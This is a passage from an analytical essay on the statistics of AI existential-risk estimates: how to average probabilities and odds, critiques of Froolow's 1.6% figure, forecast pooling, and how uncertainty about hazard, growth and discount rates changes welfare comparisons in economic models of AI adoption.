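- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50% but gives no time horizon in the cited interview, so no hazard follows from it.

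Averaging the three percentages would mix answers to three different questions.

### Froolow's estimate of 1.6%

A modeller who distrusts the upper tail might prefer the geometric mean, which gives it less weight than the arithmetic mean does. Froolow (2022), a health economist, used the geometric mean in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* and got a far lower figure than most people who study the subject give. He wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe once advanced AI exists.

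The essay starts from a model that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. Carlsmith split the path to catastrophe into steps that must all happen and gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones. Froolow adapted the model to the contest's question about AI that escapes human control, and surveyed readers of three online forums with an interest in AI risk. The survey received 42 responses, 14 from people who considered themselves at least marginally expert.

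| Step, given that AGI exists and the earlier steps have happened | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI systems | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI receives inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It gains enough power to disempower roughly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% |
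| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% |

Froolow then ran a simulation, using a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used to study why humanity sees no alien civilisations. Each run picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplied the six answers. The risk was below 3% in about 51% of the 5,000 runs and 50% or more in about 5% of them.

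The skew arises because one low answer anywhere in the chain makes the whole product low, and the other answers can't raise it because no probability exceeds 1. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a product of 1.3%. Froolow summarised the 5,000 results by their geometric mean of odds, which is 1.6%, and concluded that the risk was almost an order of magnitude lower than most experts thought.

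The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25. The geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product, which is then converted back to a probability.

### Rheingans-Yoo's reply

Ross Rheingans-Yoo objected that a probability spread over possible worlds has to be an arithmetic mean. Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose which of two other coins to flip next. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. The chance of heads on the second flip is 50%, which is the arithmetic mean of 99% and 1%. The geometric mean is 9.9%. It is also 9.9% for tails, so the two chances do not add up to 100%.

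This example does not quite apply to Froolow's method, which averaged odds, because the geometric mean of the odds here gives 50%, though only because 99% and 1% are symmetric. In Rheingans-Yoo's second example, the chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance of winning is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, it is worth $5 on average. Someone using the 9% figure would expect to lose $11 and would turn it down.

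The arithmetic mean of the risk across Froolow's simulated worlds is 9.65%, six times the headline figure of 1.6%. The essay's distribution rules out 1.6% as the overall probability of catastrophe, because the 5% of worlds with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to that probability.

Froolow replied that any single number is misleading and that the essay was mainly about the distribution. A house with a 10% annual risk of fire might really have a 1% or a 50% risk, depending on who did the wiring, and the owner should act differently in each case. Froolow still weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds as a summary but was not sure there was a principled reason to choose either mean.

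Keeping the two possibilities separate is useful if the owner can find out who did the wiring. But a planner who faces a one-time risk and must decide before learning which possibility is true needs only the overall probability, which is the arithmetic mean.

### Why the product was 18.7%

The essay presents the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% as the effect of taking uncertainty into account. But if the steps are independent, uncertainty about them has no effect on the overall probability, because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means:

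E[X₁ × X₂ × … × X₆] = E[X₁] × E[X₂] × … × E[X₆]

Suppose a chain has two steps, each with a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, the skew that Froolow describes, but the mean of all four is 25%, the product of the two 50% means.

Froolow's simulation draws each step separately, so it treats the steps as independent. Its arithmetic mean should therefore be close to the product of the arithmetic means of the survey answers for each step. When a commenter asked for that product, Froolow calculated 9.74%, compared with 9.65% in the simulation, and attributed the difference to missing answers in the survey.

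The table gave 18.7% because its "average answers" are themselves geometric means of odds. When most answers are well above 50%, this average tends to be higher than the arithmetic mean. For answers of 50% and 99%, the arithmetic mean is 74.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 91%. At the end of the chain, where most products are low, the same method gives a lower average than the arithmetic mean. The essay thus compares a figure that is too high with one that is too low, and the correct mean of the simulated risks lies between them.

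The two-step chain is a smaller example of the same problem. Taking the geometric mean of odds at each step and then multiplying gives 25%, but multiplying first and then taking the geometric mean of odds gives 12.5%. The arithmetic mean gives 25% in either order.

If the steps are not independent, the product of the means can be far from the mean of the product. In the two-step chain, suppose both probabilities are 10% or both are 90%, with equal chance. The product is then 1% or 81%, so its mean is 41% rather than 25%. Froolow acknowledged that the simulation was very sensitive to correlation between steps. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers, and then averaging across respondents, gave an arithmetic mean of about 17.3%. The simulation may therefore have understated the mean risk by almost half, because it combined one person's optimism about one step with another person's pessimism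 about the next.

A modeller should keep these correlations if alignment and containment are hard for the same underlying reasons. But if some people give high answers to every question, the correlations are partly an artefact of the survey.

There are reasons to expect real dependence. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examines a model in which humanity survives unless four layers of protection all fail: a technical plateau, a ban on very powerful AI, alignment, and oversight. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 6.25%. But aligned AI may be among the best tools for overseeing other AI. Those tools are lost if alignment fails, so Grossi raises oversight's chance of failure from 50% to 75%, which brings the chance of catastrophe to 9.4%. A ban would also have provided a crude form of oversight, and accounting for its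 failure raises the chance of catastrophe to 10.4%.

### Pooling forecasts and averaging one's own uncertainty

The geometric mean of odds is easier to justify as a way to combine several people's forecasts into one. Suppose three forecasters put the annual probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.0%, while the arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 3.7%.

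One argument for using the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after their estimates are pooled. If a discovery doubles every forecaster's odds, it also doubles the geometric mean of those odds. The arithmetic mean of probabilities lacks this property unless the weight on each forecaster also changes.

The geometric method, in turn, is sensitive to very low estimates. If the most optimistic forecaster said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the pooled estimate would fall a hundredfold, to 0.01%, while the arithmetic mean would stay at about 3.7%. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other answers. Froolow had to replace answers of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99% before averaging. The 2023 survey contains answers of both 0% and 100%, so its geometric mean of odds is undefined without a similar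 adjustment.

Averaging over one's own uncertainty differs from pooling experts' estimates. A modeller who gives each of three hypotheses a one-third chance of being true must, by the laws of probability, take the arithmetic mean of the estimates under those hypotheses. Rheingans-Yoo accepted this distinction and suggested pooling experts' estimates geometrically, forming a distribution around the result, and then taking the arithmetic mean of that distribution.

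A modeller who pools the three forecasts to 1.0% and treats that as the known risk discards the disagreement between them. Whether this is appropriate depends on what the forecasters disagree about. If they have each seen different fragments of the same evidence, the pooled forecast may be more accurate than any of the three. If they are effectively describing different worlds, such as one where alignment is easy and one where it is nearly impossible, only one of them can be right, and the modeller should treat the forecasts as competing hypotheses and average over them.

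Disagreement among forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty can move in opposite directions. In Kauk's data, newer language models' estimates had a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for older models. But the newer models gave higher upper bounds when asked for a 90% interval around their own estimate. A modeller who measured uncertainty by disagreement would have concluded that uncertainty had fallen.

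### The upper tail and long-run survival

For a hazard that lasts many years, using even the arithmetic mean of the hazard rate understates expected survival, because survival is convex in the hazard rate. The error is very large for the three equally likely hazards of 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

| Years | Survival at the mean hazard, 3.7% | Survival at the median hazard, 1% | Expected survival | Equivalent constant hazard |
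|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 96.5% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 69.1% | 90.5% | 75.4% | 2.8% |
| 40 | 22.8% | 67.0% | 55.0% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 36.8% | 42.4% | 0.86% |
| 200 | 0.06% | 13.5% | 31.8% | 0.57% |

Over one year, the mean hazard gives almost the right answer, while the median is much too optimistic. Over 40 years, the chance of survival is 23% using the mean hazard and 67% using the median, but 55% after allowing for uncertainty. Whether allowing for uncertainty raises or lowers the chance of survival therefore depends on which point estimate it replaces. The geometric mean of these hazards is 1%, the same as the median, so using it leads to the same error.

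After about 77 years, the median also underestimates the chance of survival, because the world with a 0.1% annual risk still has a 93% chance of being intact. At 200 years, that world accounts for 86% of the total chance of survival.

The 10% hazard accounts for 90% of the mean hazard but only about 1% of the expected chance of surviving 40 years. Doubling it to 20% would cut the chance of survival at the mean hazard from 23% to 6%, but would lower the expected chance only from 55.0% to 54.4%, because a world with a 10% hazard already has just a 2% chance of lasting 40 years.

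The difference can affect the choice of policy. In the 40-year race with log utility, racing beats the pause only if the chance of survival is above 60%. The chance is above 60% at the median hazard but not when averaged over the full distribution, so only the median would favour racing.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

All of this assumes that the estimates contain some information. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that the estimates contain too little to guide governments. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is a record of similar past events, which insurers have for car accidents, but nothing resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The second is a reliable theory, which physicists have for asteroid impacts, but nobody has one for the control of superintelligent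 AI. The third is personal judgment, which in their view amounts to guessing.

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterward, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the specialists gave figures close to zero.

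A good track record can't settle who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who knows the true probability of every event and one who is just as good but never goes below 1%. The second overestimates every very rare event, sometimes enormously, yet telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. This is a particular problem for the mean because it depends so heavily on the upper tail. If pessimistic forecasters exaggerate, almost all of their exaggeration carries over into the mean, and their track records won't reveal it.

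Narayanan and Kapoor also raise a problem with interpreting the reported numbers. Standard scoring rules reward a forecaster who is unsure of the probability for reporting the mean of their range, although the median might better describe their "true belief". If forecasters do report the mean, the median of a survey is a median of means, and each answer already includes that forecaster's upper tail. If they don't, even the survey's mean may leave out part of the tail.

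Shendruk (2026) repeated the complaint in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, writing that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to the claim, but that such figures have no data behind them. Grossi argues, more technically, that a model of survival should allow for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of, but that no evidence could show how likely they are. Adding one unknown layer of protection with a 50% chance of failing cuts Grossi's original 6.25% to 3.1%, and adding four such layers cuts it to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that it may be impossible to defend any specific number, or even a range.

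AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, reports in its *FAQ* that four wordings of the question produced similar medians, 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This is evidence that the researchers' answers weren't an accident of phrasing, but not that they were accurate, since people who share a bias can be consistent across wordings.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave a stronger reply, which is that uncertainty about the risk also affects the essay's own policy advice. The essay recommends policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and it rejects restrictions on AI development, which Narayanan and Kapoor think would probably increase existential risk. The reader asked how anyone could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether good policies shouldn't also work if the risk is high.

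Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle about the legitimacy of governments, but a planner can't use it to determine which policy has higher expected welfare. In Jones's second model, a planner who adopts AI without estimating the one-time risk is still betting that the risk is below the cutoff.

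The objection also matters less for some calculations than for others. An exaggerated upper tail directly lowers expected welfare when the danger is a one-time risk. For a hazard that runs for 40 years, it hardly matters whether the worst case is 10% or 20% a year, but the probability of the worst case matters a lot. Raising the probability of the 10% hazard from a third to a half, and splitting the rest equally between the other two hazards, lowers expected survival from 55% to 42%.

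## Uncertain growth and diminishing returns to consumption

Uncertainty about growth changes how much survivors consume, whereas uncertainty about the hazard rate changes humanity's chance of surviving. Growth uncertainty can raise or lower expected welfare because compounding makes consumption convex in the growth rate, but utility is concave in consumption. The sign of the Jensen gap depends on which curvature is stronger.

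### The dividing line at γ = 1

CRRA utility gives this contest an exact answer. If today's consumption is 1 and grows at rate g, utility at date t is

u = ū + e^((1−γ)gt)/(1−γ)

and its second derivative with respect to g is

(1−γ) × t² × e^((1−γ)gt)

The last two factors are positive at every future date, so the product has the same sign as 1−γ. When γ is above 1, utility is concave in the growth rate, so uncertainty about growth lowers expected welfare. When γ is below 1, utility is convex in the growth rate, so uncertainty raises expected welfare. When γ equals 1, utility is logarithmic in consumption and equals ū + gt, which is linear in g, so uncertainty has no effect. Welfare in Jones's second model is a sum of these utilities over time with positive weights, so its curvature has the same sign.

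For γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. If annual growth is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, expected utility after ten years is 6.51, compared with 6.63 if growth is certain to be 10%. Expected utility is lower under uncertain growth even though expected consumption is a third higher.

All this assumes that the modeller starts from the mean growth rate. A forecast of mean consumption already includes the benefit of compounding, so a modeller who starts there has only the concavity of utility left to account for. Uncertainty then lowers expected welfare for any γ above zero, including under log utility (γ = 1). In the ten-year example, the average multiple of 3.64 corresponds to steady growth of 12.9%, and using that rate overstates expected welfare even when γ is 1.

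### Risk cutoffs when growth is uncertain

For γ = 2, welfare in the second model is

U(g) = 350 − 1/(0.02 + g)

Raising growth from 10% to 18% adds 3.3 to welfare, while lowering it from 10% to 2% subtracts 16.7. If 2% and 18% are equally likely, expected welfare is therefore 6.7 lower than welfare at the expected growth rate of 10%, which lowers the risk cutoff from 4.9% to 3.0%. The second-order estimate of this gap is only 3.7, because the welfare curve bends much more sharply at low growth than at the mean.

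The upper end of the growth range hardly affects the cutoff. Replacing 18% growth with immediate infinite consumption raises the cutoff only to 3.7%, so a 50% chance of infinite consumption is worth less than guaranteed growth of 10%. The chance would have to be two thirds to be worth as much.

| γ | Cutoff, certain 10% growth | Cutoff, 2% or 18% | Cutoff, 2% or infinite | Certain growth worth as much as 2% or 18% |
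|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 36.4% | 36.4% | 100% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 4.2% |

The last column comes from a harmonic mean. For γ = 2, the planner adds the 2% discount rate to each possible growth rate, takes the harmonic mean of the resulting 4% and 20%, which is 6.7%, and subtracts the 2% to get 4.7%. Harmonic means stay close to the lowest values, so the slow-growth case has the most influence on the result.

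In that slow case AI adds nothing to growth, but humanity has still taken the one-time risk. For γ = 2, the probability of any acceleration therefore matters more than its size. If a modeller gives AI a 10% chance of raising growth to 82% a year and a 90% chance of leaving it at 2%, mean growth is still 10%, but the cutoff is 0.7%. Even infinite growth in the good case would raise the cutoff only to 0.8%. If growth is equally likely to be anywhere between 2% and 18%, the cutoff is 4.4%, not far below the plug-in figure.

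The first model gives a similar result. With γ = 2 and a known hazard of 1% a year, the 4.5-year race leads the pause by 0.082 at 10% growth. If growth over those years is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, the lead falls to 0.042. Uncertainty about the hazard raised the same lead by only 0.006, so over a short race, uncertainty about growth has a much larger effect.

### How long the uncertainty lasts

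These examples assume that the growth rate, once drawn, never changes. If growth is instead redrawn every year, with 2% and 18% equally likely each time, fast and slow years largely cancel and the cutoff for γ = 2 is 4.8%. If it is redrawn every decade, the cutoff is 4.3%. The cutoff falls to 3.0% only if the rate is unknown in advance and never changes afterwards, because the gap, as with the hazard, depends on uncertainty that accumulates.

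Jensen and Traeger (2012), in *Climate Policy and Growth Uncertainty*, studied the same problem with a richer model. They adapted DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate, so that the rate of technological progress varied at random, and compared the best carbon tax with and without this uncertainty. They also separated two attitudes that γ combines, aversion to risk and the wish to smooth consumption over time, and called the second η.

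With risk aversion fixed at 10, the sign of the effect depended on η:

- At η = 2, uncertainty about growth raised the optimal carbon tax for 2012 from $35 to $43 a ton. When half of each year's shock carried over to the next year's growth rate, the tax rose to $51.
- At η = 2/3, uncertainty lowered the tax from $85 to $72.
- The effect on emission cuts changed sign at about η = 1.1.

Jensen and Traeger explain the reversal by how the welfare loss from an extra ton of carbon depends on output y. Carbon damages a fraction of output, so the amount of output lost is proportional to y. But a richer society values each lost unit less, by the factor y^(−η). The welfare loss is therefore proportional to y^(1−η), which is convex in y only if η is above 1. The reversal occurs at η = 1.1 rather than exactly 1 because the share of output that people consume changes.

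The exponent 1−γ has the same role in the AI models, though the quantity being valued differs. The carbon tax measures the value of preventing a loss, and Jensen and Traeger hold expected technology fixed rather than the expected growth rate. Their result is therefore good evidence that the sign of uncertainty's effect depends on preferences, but not a direct test of the dividing line for AI. It also suggests that the size of the effect depends on whether the model separates the two attitudes. When they used a single parameter of 2 for both, as Jones does, uncertainty added only $1 to $4.5 to the tax over the century.

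### Where expected welfare does not exist

The second term of welfare in the second model is finite only if r + (γ−1)g is positive. With γ = 2 and r = 2%, growth must exceed −2%. If consumption shrinks by 2% a year forever, 1/c rises exactly as fast as discounting reduces its weight, so the losses add up to infinity. Any positive probability of permanent growth at or below −2% therefore makes expected welfare minus infinity.

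Extinction cannot have this effect, because its utility is zero. For γ = 2, utility turns negative once consumption falls below a seventh of today's level, which an economy shrinking by 2% a year reaches after 97 years. On Jones's figure for American consumption, that threshold is about $5,700 a year, more than a large part of the world's population has now. Below it, survival is worse than extinction in the model, which is a good reason to distrust the model there.

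When γ is below 1, high growth causes the problem. At γ = 0.5, the term diverges upward once growth reaches 4% a year. Any chance of such growth under AI makes expected welfare infinite, so a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Even the plug-in calculation at 10% growth gives infinite welfare. If growth without AI might also reach 4% for ever, both policies have infinite expected welfare and the comparison is undefined.

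The problem arises even if growth under AI is normally distributed. Suppose the mean is 10% and the standard deviation is 5%, so the chance of growth below −2% is only 0.8%. For γ = 2, the discounted expected value of 1/c falls for 48 years, returns to its starting level by year 96 and then rises without limit, because the unlikely scenarios in which the economy shrinks come to dominate the average.

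A Monte Carlo simulation can hide this problem. The formula 350 − 1/(0.02 + g) is valid only for growth above −2%, but a computer will also evaluate it below that. At −3% it returns 450, which is more welfare than infinite consumption would give. A modeller who feeds every draw into the formula will therefore count economic collapse as the best outcome. Draws close to −2% will also give enormous positive or negative values, so the average will not converge.

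Rare outcomes can dominate long-run choices even when every quantity is finite. In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2025) study someone who controls an uncertain growth process over a long horizon and maximises expected utility. They find that the best actions are generally responses to arbitrarily unlikely events. The person may forgo great wealth for fear of ruin, or make choices that will almost surely disappoint in the hope of great wealth.

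### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman reached a related result without assuming permanent decline. His model has two dates, the present and a future about two centuries away. People don't know the spread of the probability distribution for the logarithm of future consumption and must estimate it from a limited number of observations.

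If the distribution is a bell curve with a known spread, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is finite. Averaging over possible spreads turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fatter tails. In those tails, the probability of a deviation falls only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially as log consumption falls. The value eventually rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value is infinite. More observations make the tails thinner, but the expected value remains infinite for any finite number of observations.

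John Geweke's *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) finds that expected utility can exist under one distribution, or one set of prior information, and fail to exist under another.

Weitzman then makes the answer finite by assuming a floor on consumption, below which people die. He bases the floor on how much consumption people would give up to lower the probability of catastrophe. With γ = 2, if a life is valued at 100 years of consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If civilisation is valued at ten times as much per person, the floor is 0.1%. The *dismal theorem* states that the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption grows without limit as the value placed on survival rises and the floor falls toward zero.

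The floor makes the result finite, but its value depends on where the floor is set. Suppose that in Jones's second model, with γ = 2 and no extinction risk, AI brings 10% growth with probability 95% and a permanent decline of 2% a year with probability 5%. With the pause, growth is certain to be 2%, and welfare is 325.

| Limit on the decline | Welfare if decline occurs | Expected welfare of the race |
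|---|---|---|
| None | minus infinity | minus infinity |
| Consumption stops falling at 0.1% of today's | −45 | 322 |
| Consumption stops falling at 1% of today's | 70 | 328 |
| Utility never falls below that of extinction | 203 | 335 |
| Decline ends after 50 years, then 2% growth | 275 | 338 |

The race is the worse choice with a floor of 0.1% and the better choice with a floor of 1%. Each tenfold cut in the floor lowers welfare in the declining world by another 115, and we could not learn from any data which floor is right.

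### Objections to the theorem

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010), the economist who created DICE, objected that the theorem needs very special assumptions. The first he discusses is that utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the probability that it will strike. Real societies accept tiny probabilities of ruin when avoiding them is extremely expensive. The divergence disappears if utility instead approaches a very low but finite value.

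The theorem also requires the tail to be fat enough. Nordhaus studies a case in which large falls in consumption follow a power law, and finds that the theorem applies only if γ exceeds one plus the exponent of that law. He estimated the exponent from ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of at least 15%, it was about 4.2, so γ would have to exceed 5.2. For falls of more than 70%, it was about 2.4, with a wide margin of error. An exponent of 2.4 lowers the threshold to 3.4, not far above the highest γ that Jones uses.

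This evidence is reassuring about slumps like those of the past. It is weaker for AI, because countries in a slump could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, whereas a worldwide collapse would leave no other country able to help. The evidence also doesn't address the second model, where welfare is minus infinity because the decline lasts forever rather than because of a fat tail. The best response to that result is to ask whether permanent decline is believable. If the decline ends after 50 years and growth returns to 2%, welfare is finite, at 275, compared with 325 under uninterrupted growth.

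Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem contains no policies. An infinite expected loss can't guide action if it remains under every available policy, as with an asteroid that nobody could deflect. Similarly, if racing and pausing both carry some chance of permanent decline, both have expected welfare of minus infinity and the model can't rank them, even if one is far more likely to avoid the decline.

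Weitzman had anticipated the suggestion that modellers cut off the tail. He argued that bounding the utility function or truncating the distribution leaves an uncomfortably large number that depends on a bound nobody understands. Only firm prior knowledge that limits the total damage would remove the problem. In a later reply to critics, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind the approach than to its particulars.

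Both sides are partly right about AI. A modeller can always make the average finite, and for γ above 1 this requires only a floor, because utility has an upper bound. Modellers should state the floor they use and report results for more than one value. If the conclusion changes with the floor, as it does between the two in the table, the calculation has not settled the question.

For γ below 1, the risk cutoff depends on an arbitrary choice of when rapid growth ends. For example, take γ = 0.5 and consumption that would grow at 2% forever without AI. If AI raises growth to 10% for a century and consumption is constant after that, the cutoff is 89%. It rises to 99% if the rapid growth lasts two centuries.

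### Tolerable risk in Growiec and Prettner's model

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate the largest probability of immediate extinction that a planner should accept in return for faster growth. Without AI in control of the economy, growth is 1.75% a year. The table gives their results for a discount rate of 3%, where γ is their coefficient of relative risk aversion.

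| Growth with AI | γ = 0.7 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 8.7% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |
| 10% | any below 100% | 20% | 0.18% | 0.0009% |
| 20% | any below 100% | 35% | 0.25% | 0.0011% |
| 30% | any below 100% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 40% | any below 100% | 53% | 0.30% | 0.0012% |

In the entries for γ = 0.7 and growth of 10% or more, welfare is infinite. At a discount rate of 0.2%, it is infinite for this γ even without AI, and Growiec and Prettner mark the comparison as "not defined".

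Each entry treats growth as known. Growiec and Prettner list random growth rates among the things their framework cannot handle, but an unknown rate that stays constant only requires averaging welfare across rows. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 5% or 40%, for a mean of 22.5%. With γ = 1.5, the tolerable risk is 0.26% at the mean rate and 0.20% after averaging welfare. With γ = 1, it is 38% either way. With γ = 0.7, the chance of 40% growth alone is enough for the planner to accept any risk below 100%.

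Growiec and Prettner's tolerable risks for γ above 1 are far lower than Jones's, mostly because of the value they place on life rather than risk aversion. They set utility to zero at subsistence, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level. For γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's estimate of 6. With a value of 6 and their other inputs unchanged, the tolerable risk at 30% growth would be about 16% instead of 0.28%.

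The value of life also explains why the entries fall so steeply from column to column. With utility fixed at zero at subsistence, the implied value of a year of life rises from 11 years of consumption at γ = 1 to about 47,000 at γ = 2. The low figures in Growiec and Prettner's table therefore depend on a value of life far above any that governments use. Jones instead adjusts ū to keep the value at 6 years of consumption for every γ, which isolates the effect of diminishing returns and makes his cutoffs the better guide to it.

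Returns to growth still diminish in each of their columns. For γ = 1.5, doubling growth from 5% to 10% raises the tolerable risk by about three quarters, but doubling it from 20% to 40% raises it by less than a fifth. The effect of growth also flattens when extinction is certain but delayed. With γ = 1.5, the planner would accept AI only if extinction came at least 228 years after the takeover at 5% growth, or 194 years at 40%. Under log utility, the minimums are 92 and 37 years.

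### Uncertainty about growth without AI

For γ above 1, uncertainty about growth under AI lowers the expected welfare of racing and so favours pausing. With γ = 2 and growth of either 2% or 18%, a planner who faces a one-time risk of 4% should pause, although racing would look better if growth were simply set to their average, 10%. This result depends on knowing the growth rate under a pause well.

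Jones uses growth of 2% a year, the American average over the past 150 years, but future growth could differ. Growiec and Prettner say that without transformative AI, growth could be slower because of ageing populations and diminishing returns to research, or faster because of more limited uses of AI.

Equal uncertainty about growth would reduce expected welfare much more under the pause than under the race. At γ = 2, the curvature of welfare with respect to growth is 27 times as large at 2% growth as at 10%, so a little uncertainty about slow growth can reduce expected welfare as much as a lot of uncertainty about fast growth. The table keeps growth under AI at 2% or 18% and varies what the planner believes about growth without AI.

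| Growth without AI, equal odds | Expected welfare of the pause | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for certain | 325.0 | 3.0% |
| 1.5% or 2.5% | 324.6 | 3.1% |
| 1% or 3% | 323.3 | 3.5% |
| 0% or 4% | 316.7 | 5.5% |

The plug-in cutoff is 4.9%, so in the last row uncertainty about growth favours racing overall. The two effects cancel when growth without AI could be about 1.8 points above or below 2%, even though growth under AI could be 8 points above or below its mean. Uncertainty therefore doesn't favour pausing whenever growth is slightly better known without AI than with it. But a planner who is confident that long-run growth without AI will be within a point of 2% should still conclude that uncertainty favours pausing.

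The conclusion also changes if AI reliably adds to the growth that would have occurred without it. Suppose growth without AI is either 0% or 4%, and AI adds eight percentage points either way. Growth under AI is then 8% or 12%, and the cutoff rises to 7.3%. AI then acts as insurance against permanent stagnation, which for γ = 2 reduces welfare far more than growing at 8% instead of 12% does.

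## Uncertain mortality and the value of a long future

Growth determines how well people live each year. Death rates and extinction hazards determine how many years there are. Suppose a constant stream of welfare, worth 1 a year, ends at a known hazard h. The chance that it is still running after t years is e^(−ht), and adding this up over all future years gives

∫₀^∞ e^(−ht) dt = 1/h

At a hazard of 1% a year, the stream is worth 100. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the stream is worth 1,000 in one case and 53 in the other, an average of 526. The function 1/h is convex, so uncertainty raises the expected value for any given mean hazard. The 0.1% case accounts for 95% of the average. The second-order estimate understates the increase due to uncertainty, giving 81 instead of 426.

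The average depends mostly on the low end of the range. Doubling the upper hazard to 3.8% would reduce the average from 526 to 513, while halving the lower hazard to 0.05% would raise it to 1,026.

If hazards can be arbitrarily close to zero, the average may be infinite. With the exponential belief used earlier and a mean hazard of 1%, the first 1,000 years are worth 240, the first 10,000 are worth 462, and each further tenfold extension adds about 230, so the total has no upper limit. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* reports a similar result for the rate of time preference. In its model, the expected discounted harm from climate change approaches infinity if there is even an infinitesimal probability that the rate is near zero.

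A positive discount rate ρ removes the problem, because 1/(ρ + h) cannot exceed 1/ρ. It also shrinks the gap between the average value and the value at the mean hazard. At a discount rate of 1%, the hazards of 0.1% and 1.9% give an average value of 63, compared with 50 at the mean hazard.

### Weitzman's lowest possible rate

Discounting at a constant rate is mathematically the same as surviving at a constant hazard. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, applied this mathematics to projects whose effects last for centuries. Nobody knows what interest rates will be in the distant future, since they depend on technology, the environment and much else. Weitzman's central point is that an evaluator should average the discount factors e^(−rt), which convert future dollars into present ones, rather than the rates themselves.

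If rate rⱼ has probability pⱼ, the rate that applies at time t is

R(t) = Σ pⱼ rⱼ e^(−rⱼt) / Σ pⱼ e^(−rⱼt)

High rates lose weight in this average over time, just as dangerous worlds do in the average hazard among survivors. In the limit, only the lowest rate remains. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, R(t) starts at 2%, falls to 1.24% after 100 years and is almost exactly 1% after 300. A dollar received in 300 years is then worth 2.5 cents today, ten times its value at a known rate of 2%.

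The argument has influenced governments. Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014) describe in *Declining Discount Rates* how the United Kingdom and France adopted discount rates that decline with time, and ask whether the United States should do the same.

Weitzman also concluded that policy should lean toward what would be best if the low rate were correct, because that case carries the most weight in the average. But the derivation assumes that the project is small relative to the economy and that its payoff is uncorrelated with the state of the world. Advanced AI would satisfy neither condition. It could change death rates, and therefore the planner's discount rate, so we need to know which policy an uncertain rate applies under.

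### A death rate common to both policies

In Jones's second model, the effective discount rate r includes mortality. Suppose AI has no effect on mortality, but the death rate is uncertain, so that r is equally likely to be 1% or 3% whether society races or pauses. With ρ − b at 1%, annual mortality is then either zero or 2%, a deliberately wide range. The figures are for γ = 2.

| Effective discount rate | Welfare without AI | Welfare with AI, 10% growth | Risk cutoff |
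|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for certain | 325.0 | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| 1% for certain | 666.7 | 690.9 | 3.5% |
| 3% for certain | 213.3 | 225.6 | 5.5% |
| 1% or 3%, equal odds | 440.0 | 458.3 | 4.0% |

Uncertainty lowers the cutoff from 4.9% to 4.0%, which favours pausing. The new cutoff is close to the 3.5% that would apply at the low rate, because welfare is about three times as large at that rate.

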